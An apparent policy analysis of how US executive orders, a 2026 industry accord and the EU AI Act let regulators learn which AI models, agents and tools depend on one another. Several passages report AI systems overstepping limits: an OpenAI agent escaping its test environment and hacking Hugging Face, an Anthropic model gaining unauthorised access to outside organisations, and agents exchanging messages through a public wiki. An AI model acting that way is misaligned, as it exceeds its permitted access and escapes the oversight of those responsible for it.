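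BIS's justification for the rule gives the best argument for asking about dependencies. The bureau reasoned that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive. It concluded that the government must know who can supply those models and whether they are reliable, because defence products often leave little margin for error. This is a better reason for collecting safety tests than the claim that an unsafe model is unavailable. BIS also described the reports as part of "an ongoing assessment of the AI industry", which brings them closer to an industry study. But BIS's list of questions did not include which weapons rely on which models, which is the natural thing to ask if the concern is that weapons will rely on them.

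### The case for and against a computing threshold

BIS took public comments until 11 October 2024 and asked especially for views on the quarterly schedule, how the answers would be stored, and the thresholds. Storage mattered because a file describing how each leading laboratory protects its weights would help anyone trying to steal them. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive".

The main attraction of a computing threshold is that a company can apply it before training begins. The company knows roughly how many operations it has budgeted but may not learn what the model can do until months later. The threshold also excluded small companies from the rule. BIS said 10<sup>26</sup> operations was more than all or virtually all models then in use had needed for training.

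The objection is that computation is a poor measure of danger. Developers keep getting the same ability from less training computation, so a fixed threshold leaves increasingly capable models unreported. A developer can also improve a model's results after training by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem, and neither counts towards the total. Biden's order allowed Commerce to update the thresholds, which would help if it lowered them. But BIS suggested that updates might limit how many more companies had to report, which implies raising them.

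For a rule about dangerous new models, the threshold is defensible as a first filter, because BIS can use it to pick out models and then ask follow-up questions about what they do. It works much worse for dependencies, where the harm from a failure depends mostly on who uses the model and for what. A regulator concerned with dependencies would do better to count customers, critical uses or transactions. These are harder to measure in advance, but a company that bills its customers already has some of the figures.

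The quarterly schedule has a similar weakness. Large training runs take months to plan, so four notices a year would catch most of them in good time, but would miss many cases where an agent is switched to a different model.

### How the proposal ended

A proposed rule creates no duty to report until the agency issues a final version, and Commerce had not issued one when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump directed officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says Trump "eliminated" Biden's AI policies immediately on returning to office.

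Revoking Biden's executive order removed one of the authorities BIS had cited for the proposed rule, but did not by itself withdraw the proposal. The other authorities were the Defense Production Act and Executive Order 13603, a 2012 order that delegates the President's powers under the Act. Commerce could propose a rule again under those authorities, but it would need to rewrite the text, which was built around Biden's instructions, and in practice take new comments. Companies owe no reports under the old notice, whether or not Commerce formally withdraws it.

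### The June 2026 order

Trump's next major order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, takes a voluntary approach. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to design a framework with AI developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

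BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the review window had shrunk from 90 days to 30, and that companies still feared the voluntary system would become mandatory. The order offers them some protection because section 3(c) bars reading the frontier-model section as authority for compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. That section does not mention compulsory reporting, however, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so BIS could still conduct a survey under section 705.

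The order also drops the computing threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. This partly answers the objection to counting operations, because a small model with dangerous skills could qualify. But the tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that ran half the country's payments could fail to qualify if it were weak at hacking. A developer that never comes forward may also never have its model tested.

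The order mentions agents once, in section 4, where Trump tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use "AI agents" to do it. Prosecutors can seek records about a particular crime, but this doesn't give anyone an ongoing picture of how agents connect. The order does not require anyone to report incidents or dependencies.

Two voluntary arrangements might still reveal a few dependencies. Developers and the government are to choose which trusted partners get early access to a model, so officials would know some of its first users. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work with the government to find and fix software flaws. If the clearinghouse found a flaw in a widely used tool server, it would have to rely on companies to voluntarily disclose which agents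 call that server.

### The order and the accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump signed another executive order, and he and six technology companies signed a separate accord. Only the order has legal force. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), agencies must use the new term in letters, reports and policy documents, but the existing statutory definition of AI still applies.

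The order gives companies no new reporting duties for now, but it could affect future ones. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. BIS's 2024 proposal used that statutory definition, and a future reporting law might do the same. A definition focused on highly capable models could leave out the simple agent that negotiates office furniture prices.

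The accord deals with safety more directly. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and its signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), it sets out four layers of oversight for each company:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use;
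2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the others and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer comes close to addressing agents. Companies are to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The summit followed a series of security failures, including one at OpenAI that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and led to a class action against OpenAI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A model that breaks into another company's systems creates a connection that neither company planned and no list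 of suppliers would include, so a regulator could learn of it only from logs or an incident report.

Under the accord, however, reports of such an incident would go to the company's own board. The accord does not provide for reports to the government, or for records of which customers, tools or other agents a company's models connect with. A company could therefore follow all four layers and still give its regulator no information about these connections.

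No one can compel the companies to follow the accord, either. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, points to the wording: the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, but say they "will" meet regularly and set safety standards together. A closing line states more firmly that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", but it creates no penalty and gives no agency a right to inspect.

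*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the framework as in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves questions unanswered. *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (Atlantic Council, 2026) argues that it needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

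Making the accord binding would only partly solve the problem of mapping dependencies, because the reports would still go to company boards. The accord may help indirectly, however. If companies carry out the audits, they will create written records of how their models behave and what those models have gained access to. BIS could try to obtain those records under section 705 if it could connect them to a proper study of industrial capacity.

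### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said it would consult AI companies, critical infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

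*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the force had begun work on a 120-day timetable and had told AI laboratories to report incidents. The force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Companies that want good relations with the White House have reason to comply, but an instruction from a task force creates no legal duty unless a statute supports it.

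Incident reports could also reveal links that the 2024 rule would have missed. A useful report on a rogue agent would name the outside systems it reached, the tools it used and the model behind it. But the government would learn about each link only after something had gone wrong, and it would hear from the laboratories, which may not know what their customers' agents have done. Trump could try to use section 705 to make such reports compulsory, but it is uncertain whether that section will remain in force after the Act's main powers expire on 11 December.

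## Information that the EU AI Act makes companies pass to one another

The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) imposes binding duties on AI companies, whereas the United States has relied mainly on voluntary commitments from them since January 2025. Several of the Act's duties require a company to explain its product to the firms that build on it or use it, but not routinely to regulators.

The Act has no separate category for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers (firms that use a system under their own authority), and that several sets of duties can apply to one agent. In the example network, the US laboratory provides the model, the software firm provides the payments agent and the bank deploys it. The software firm is also a "downstream provider", the Act's term for a firm that builds an AI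 system on its own or another firm's model.

Three provisions make information move between these companies.

| Provision | Who informs whom | Applies from | Open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) | Model provider informs downstream providers | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | Yes, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Article 25(4) | Supplier informs the provider of a high-risk system, under a written agreement | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, but not for general-purpose AI models |
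| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system informs deployers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the later dates. The rules apply from December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding whether a person can get a loan, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

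The payments agent is probably not high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. Of the three provisions, only Article 53(1)(b) is likely to apply to the example network as it stands. To see how the other two work, suppose the software firm also sells the bank a loan agent that uses the same model to assess consumers' applications.

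### What a model developer must tell the firms that build on its model

Article 53(1)(b) covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and fit into many systems. The provider must write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to firms that intend to build the model into their own systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the documentation must give those firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and let them meet their own duties under the Act.

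*Annex XII*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, sets out the minimum contents. The right-hand column below shows what the US laboratory might write.

| Annex XII item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the types of system that can use the model | Writing, coding and running agents, including in finance |
| Acceptable use policies | No use for surveillance or weapons |
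| Release date and methods of distribution | May 2026, directly and through two cloud marketplaces |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware or software | Can call any tool that the customer describes in a standard format |
| Relevant software versions | Version 3 or later of the laboratory's programming kit |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Transformer, 600 billion parameters |
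| Licence | Commercial terms |
| Technical means needed for integration | Connection guide and test environment |
| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Text and images in, text out, up to a million tokens |
| Data used for training, testing and validation | Public web pages and licensed books, with duplicates removed |

Under the item on outside hardware and software, the laboratory must describe what the model can connect to, but it does not have to say which tools customers have connected. The first item likewise covers the types of system that could use the model rather than the systems that actually use it. The list of distribution methods might name a cloud company that sells access to the model, but the laboratory does not have to say whose computers run the model, which is link 3 in the example network.

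The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), known in English as the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, shows how developers can meet this duty. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the legal duty applies whether or not a developer signs. The Model Documentation Form in its transparency chapter combines the Annex XII items with the longer list that authorities may request, and marks which entries are for downstream providers.

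Signatories publish contact details so that downstream providers can request the documentation. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the signatory should normally supply it within 14 days. Signatories also update the form when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. These old versions could help an investigator establish what a software firm could have known about the model at the time of an incident.

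One entry on the form records a dependency, because a developer whose model is a modified version of someone else's must name the original. If many developers built on the same open model, their forms would show that their models might share its flaws. The form has no entry for the systems that customers have built on a developer's model.

### Open-source models

A developer does not have to provide the Article 53(1)(b) documentation if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that the licence must allow others to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models add that a licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or excludes companies with more than a certain number of users. Some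 open-weight models therefore do not qualify for the exemption, even though anyone can download them.

The exemption also does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in BIS's 2024 proposal, so it covers more models.

Whether the exemption applies matters for link 6, the open-weight model behind the equipment supplier's agent. The supplier built its own agent, so it counts as a downstream provider even if it never sells the agent. If the exemption applies, the supplier has to work with whatever the developer has published; otherwise, it can have the full Annex XII documentation. Either way, Article 53 does not require the supplier to tell the developer that it uses the model.

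### When changing a product brings new duties

A firm that fine-tunes a model does not usually become its provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that only firms that make substantial changes do, while others remain providers only of the systems they build. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for a substantial change at one third of the computation used to train the original model.

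Suppose the laboratory trained its model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The software firm would become a model provider only if it used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to modify the model. Fine-tuning the model on payment records with 10<sup>22</sup> operations would use one ten-thousandth of that threshold. A firm that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a substitute threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is one third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This is one-thirtieth of the threshold in the example, so if a developer keeps its training figure secret, its customers could have to document changes that use less computation.

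A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification, including any new training data. The threshold is easy to apply but a poor guide to what a downstream user needs to know. A small amount of fine-tuning could make a model much more likely to send money without confirmation, and the firm that did it would not have to give anyone model documentation.

Under Article 25(1), a company also takes on the duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes so. For example, the bank would become a provider if it started using the payments agent to assess loan applicants.

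According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the amended text would then require the software firm, as the original provider, to hand over technical documentation where relevant, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The firm can avoid these duties by clearly specifying beforehand that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many software firms will probably put this in their terms, since it is easy to do.

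### The written agreement behind a high-risk system

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. For the loan agent, the software firm would need such an agreement with the laboratory.

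The Digital Omnibus added "AI model" to this list. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that negotiators wanted to extend cooperation to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The maximum fine is now €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

The Act leaves the details to the parties. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) suggests that suppliers could disclose a product's known risks, how they tested it, what makes it perform worse and what security weaknesses it has. They could also share their logs. A provider that reaches a model over the internet typically cannot access these, yet they may be the best evidence of what passed between the two companies. A supplier can refuse requests that go beyond what the provider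 needs for a specific duty under the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary template contract terms.

Suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under an open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. The developer of an open model may owe no Annex XII documentation, but if a firm it does not know downloads the model and builds a loan agent on it, Article 25(4) appears to require a written agreement between them. It is hard to see how the developer could arrange one.

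Longer supply chains cause a similar problem. If the software firm builds the loan agent on another company's ready-made agent platform, and the platform uses the laboratory's model, Article 25(4) read literally requires the software firm to reach agreements with both companies. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which the software firm deals with the platform and the platform gets what it needs from the laboratory. This is more practical, because a provider may not even know who all its indirect suppliers are. But Article 25(4) largely does not specify what the laboratory would owe the platform, so that would depend on their own contract. A chain would also make the agreements less useful for mapping, since each might show only one link and an investigator would have to follow them from firm to firm.

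### Instructions for the firms that use a high-risk system

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions to deployers. For the loan agent, the software firm would have to give the bank its name and contact details and explain what the agent is for, how accurate and secure it is, and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous. The instructions must also cover how people can oversee the agent, what computing resources and maintenance it needs, how to collect and read its logs, and any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance.

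These instructions should help the bank use the agent safely, but Article 13 does not require the software firm to name the laboratory, the model or the companies whose tools the agent calls. The bank could therefore receive complete instructions and still be unable to tell its supervisor whose model decides on its loans.

Publishing the agent as open source would not remove this duty. The Act excludes many open-source systems, but Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* confirms that high-risk ones remain covered.

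### How far news of a model update travels

Suppose the laboratory updates its model in March 2028, and the new version calls tools more often without asking a person to confirm. Both of the bank's agents use the new version.

The laboratory has to revise its Annex XII documentation because the update changes how the model interacts with outside software. But Article 53(1)(b) requires the laboratory to "make available" the new version, which may only mean putting it where customers can find it if they look. Schnurr distinguishes between "push", where a supplier sends information unprompted, and "pull", where the customer has to ask. Pull works badly for updates because customers may not know there is anything to ask for.

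| Company | What it learns about the payments agent | What it learns about the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Can read the revised documentation, but may get no alert unless its contract requires one | Should get an alert if its Article 25(4) agreement covers updates |
| Bank | Whatever its contract with the software firm provides | Should get revised instructions if the change affects something they cover, such as human oversight |
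| Operator of a tool server | Nothing | Nothing |
| Company whose agent deals with the bank's | Nothing | Nothing |

The bank may therefore learn that its loan agent needs closer supervision, but not that a new model is the reason. It may learn nothing about the payments agent, though that agent could be spending money with fewer checks. The tool server's operator might notice a sudden rise in requests but would have no right to an explanation. None of these three provisions requires anyone to notify a regulator of the update.

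Even less information goes back to the laboratory. The software firm does not have to tell the laboratory that it has built a payments agent on the model. The laboratory may know the firm as a paying customer, but the two may have no contract if the firm buys access through a cloud marketplace. An Article 25(4) agreement is a partial exception, because a supplier that signs one learns that its product is part of a high-risk system.

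The Act also requires companies to report problems with high-risk systems only part of the way back up the supply chain. If the bank finds that the loan agent is causing serious harm, Article 26(5) requires it to tell the software firm. Schnurr points out that the Act's incident-reporting article does not separately require other companies in the supply chain to cooperate, so any help from the laboratory would have to come through the Article 25(4) agreement. Ten software firms could report the same fault to the authorities while the laboratory, which is best placed to recognise a common cause, heard from only a few of them.

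### When an agent finds its own tools

Article 25(4) relies on companies knowing who their suppliers are, but they may not know if an agent picks tools as it works. Suppose the loan agent needs an exchange rate to value an applicant's foreign income. It searches a public directory, finds a tool server and calls it. The server's operator has no contract with the software firm or the bank and does not know that either exists.

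Read literally, Article 25(4) makes the operator a supplier, because it covers tools and services that are "used or integrated" in a high-risk system, and the loan agent has used this one. The open-source exemption is unlikely to help, since web services may be free to use but, as Schnurr notes, seldom have an open-source licence. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, also reads the provision broadly. It says builders need information from their tool providers as well as their model providers, and written agreements where the system is high-risk. On this reading, the software firm would have to stop the loan agent from calling any tool whose operator had not signed an agreement.

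Schnurr argues for a narrower rule, under which a company is a supplier only if it has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, duties designed for loan or recruitment systems could spread to ordinary websites unrelated to AI. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, part of the Act's preamble, gives this some support because it refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", and here the agent, not the provider, chose the tool. Schnurr's paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe. Its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project. Large suppliers of digital services would benefit from the narrower rule, though the centre states that its members are not responsible for the paper's views.

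Nannini and colleagues argue that tool providers fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories, and that Article 25(4) presupposes contracts that cannot exist when an agent picks its tools at run time. Jones calls the Act "structurally inadequate" for such agents, according to *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI*. The article accepts that there are practical difficulties, but objects that critics conflate them with the separate question of whether the Act's definitions cover agents at all.

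Schnurr's rule is the most workable, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "used", and a preamble cannot override the text of an article. The rule could also discourage firms from choosing tools carefully. A software firm that selected ten tools would need ten agreements, while a competitor that let its agent find tools on the internet would need none. The competitor would still have to show that its system was accurate and secure, which is difficult when the system relies on tools that nobody has checked. Both firms may therefore limit their agents to an approved list.

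Many real cases fall between a signed contract and no prior dealings. If the software firm registers for access to the tool server and accepts its standard terms, the firm has a contract with the server's operator, but it may not concern the loan agent specifically. Schnurr would let the operator exclude high-risk uses in those terms, unless the operator knew about the use and had accepted it. If the bank itself connects the tool, the operator's contract is with the bank, but Article 25(4) requires an agreement with the system's provider.

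The same question arises when a second agent does work for the first. If the loan agent asks another company's agent to check an applicant's identity, that company is providing a service much as a tool server does. According to Arthur, a vendor of AI monitoring software, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 require companies to assess agentic systems as a whole, which may strengthen this view. But even the literal reading would be hard to apply to an applicant's agent that negotiates the interest rate with the bank's agent, because the applicant's agent supplies nothing to the bank's system. The same is true of link 5, the negotiation between the payments agent and the equipment supplier's agent, even if the payments agent were high-risk.

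The answer may matter more to the software firm than to the company that runs the tool. The new fines cover breaches of Article 25(4) by "providers and operators". The Act defines an operator as anyone in one of several roles connected with an AI system, such as provider, deployer or importer. A company that only publishes exchange rates has none of these roles, so it could be a supplier under Article 25(4) without being subject to the fines.

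According to humanxai (2026), the Commission must issue guidelines on applying Article 25 and was still inviting suggestions for them in May 2026. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to keep an exhaustive inventory of each agent's actions, data flows and connected systems in the meantime.

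## Information that EU authorities can demand under the AI Act

The documents that AI companies exchange under the AI Act help a regulator only if it has the power to obtain them. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and has been able to enforce the rules on them since 2 August 2026. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products sold in the EU follow EU rules, supervise most of the systems built on those models. Their strongest powers concern high-risk systems and will have little practical effect before December 2027.

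### The file that a model developer must keep

Under Article 53(1)(a), the developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and provide it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which are reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. The developer also gives many of the same items to firms that build on its model. The regulator's version adds how the developer trained the model, why it made its main design choices, and how much computation and energy it used. If the model poses systemic risk, the documentation must also cover the developer's tests and, where applicable, how the software components feed into one another.

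Even so, the US laboratory would not have to name the software firm in its file, and might not have to name the cloud provider that runs the finished model. The open-source exemption also covers this file, so there may be no file for the equipment supplier's open-weight model.

Developers don't routinely submit these files. Apart from reporting incidents, their main standing duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the computing threshold for systemic risk.

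### Requests, evaluations and fines

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a model provider for documentation that the provider already has to keep. The Commission may also ask for other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", as quoted by Better Regulation, a legal database. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends a request.

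Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes requests for information as the first of three escalating powers. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. The European Commission's *Article 92* explains that the Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. An evaluation might show that a model obeys hostile instructions from another agent, but it would not show which companies' agents use the model. Under Article 93, the Commission can then order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw its model.

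Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that they also apply to incomplete or misleading answers and to refusals of access. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, compared with $10,000 for refusing to answer under section 705 of the US Defense Production Act.

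### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received them, mainly companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

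The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but not a request made by formal decision. Articles 91 and 101, which govern models, do not distinguish between the two, so on their wording the Commission could fine a model provider for not answering.

The Office also opened a channel for complaints from downstream providers. If the software firm complained about the laboratory's documentation, the Office would learn about link 2, the firm's dependency on the laboratory's model. But complaints would reveal such dependencies only when companies were in dispute, so the Office's list of them would be very incomplete.

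Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, to exchange messages, according to Cornelißen. The incident revealed a connection through a website that no list of OpenAI's suppliers would have included. The Commission would not say when it received the report, although OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly.

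By October the Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used".

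In November the Commission asked both companies for more details about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, and formal investigations could open this month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. In the questions reported so far, the Commission has not asked for a list of customers or connected systems.

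Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act excludes testing done before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company would find it hard to rely on the exclusion if the model was already on sale in the EU. The Commission's case is weaker for an unreleased model, even though an escaped test agent can create an unplanned connection.

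### Why "systemic risk" does not describe a network

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely through the companies that use them. Systemic risk is therefore a property of a model, and a model that crosses the computing threshold can qualify as posing systemic risk even if it has few customers.

Suppose instead that 5,000 purchasing agents run on ten smaller models and trade with one another. A fault could spread from agent to agent until many stopped paying their suppliers. If none of the ten models is classified as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, no developer has to report the incident under Article 55 or assess how the agents affect one another.

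The Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk based partly on how widely businesses use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This count does not show whether those users' agents interact with each other.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed for AI systems

The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. It also clarified that systems already on the market on those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly.

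This exemption also covers later sales of the same type and model. If the software firm first sold its loan agent in November 2027, it could still sell the unchanged agent to new banks in 2030 without the documentation the Act otherwise requires. Replacing the underlying AI model might count as a significant change, but the Omnibus does not settle this.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive authority over most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. The Office now also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include many systems from financial institutions.

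| Who sells the bank its agent | Who supervises the agent's provider | Who supervises the bank's use of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm, using the laboratory's model | National authority | National authority |
| Laboratory, using its own model | AI Office | National authority |

The Office can order a company to keep data and documents about the systems the Office supervises. Much like the record-keeping power in section 705, this could prevent the loss of an agent's logs. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores a formal demand. But it may use the information it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it could not simply use the answers to map AI dependencies for financial supervisors.

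The Commission is still preparing detailed rules for these proceedings. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has commented on the draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. National authorities may take longer to get ready. Member states had until August 2025 to notify the Commission of their single contact points. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

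### The register of high-risk systems

Article 49 requires providers to register most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III before putting them on the market. The entries go into an EU database that the Commission maintains under Article 71, and most are public. For the loan agent, the software firm would give its name, the agent's purpose, a short description of the data the agent uses and how it works, and the countries where it is available.

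The form has no field for the underlying model, the tools or the customers. The bank does not have to register its use of the agent, because that duty applies only to deployers that are public bodies. The payments agent probably falls outside Annex III, in which case it will not appear.

Providers must still register a system listed in Annex III if they conclude that it poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. Under the Omnibus, they no longer have to summarise their reasons for that conclusion or list the countries where they offer the system. They must keep a written assessment, which national authorities can request.

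The register still gives authorities a list of companies to question, which they lack for agents in general. An authority could find every registered provider of credit-scoring systems and ask each for its technical documentation.

### Two places where the Act mentions other AI systems

That documentation is the best source of information under the Act about links between systems. Annex IV requires the provider of a high-risk system to describe how the system interacts, or can interact, with outside hardware or software, "including with other AI systems". Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale and, where relevant, analyse its interaction with other AI systems.

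Take the loan agent again, with the tool server, the identity-checking agent and the applicants' own agents that it deals with.

| Record | What it might show about the loan agent | When an authority sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, description of development | It uses the laboratory's model, which the software firm adapted | On request |
| Annex IV, description of interactions | It can call outside tools and exchange messages with other agents | On request |
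| Article 72, monitoring analysis | It approves larger loans when an applicant's agent negotiates | On request |

The software firm holds all three records. It must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market but does not routinely send it to anyone. Most providers of Annex III systems also assess their own compliance, so an outside body may never read the documentation.

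Article 74 normally makes a bank's financial supervisor responsible for high-risk systems that the bank uses in direct connection with its financial services. That supervisor could therefore demand these records from the software firm, even if the firm is not a financial company.

The description of development is the most useful of the three for mapping dependencies, although it does not mention "other AI systems". Annex IV requires the provider to explain how it used or modified systems and tools from third parties. The software firm would find it hard to do this without identifying the laboratory's model. If an authority collected 50 such files, it could see how many lenders' systems relied on the same model.

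The description of interactions is less precise. It covers what a system "can be used" to interact with, so the software firm could write that the agent communicates with any other agent that follows a common protocol. This may well satisfy Annex IV without naming any company. A list would also be hard to keep current if the agent interacts with new applicants' agents every day.

Article 72 comes closer to covering interconnections because it requires monitoring of the system in use. The software firm might discover that the loan agent accepts false income figures from one kind of applicant's agent. But the firm may depend on the bank for the data. The monitoring is also meant to check that the firm's own product still complies, so the firm would learn how other agents affect the loan agent, but not the reverse.

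The provider also initially decides whether an analysis is "relevant", and Article 72 does not specify what the analysis should contain. The Commission could address this in its guidance on monitoring plans, which it must publish with a template by 2 September 2027. The template could ask providers to list the outside systems their product contacts most often. However, the Omnibus replaced a planned binding template with a voluntary one, so a provider could omit the list.

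### Reports of serious incidents

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the national authority of the member state where they happen. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to the Office, which passes the information on. The provider generally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

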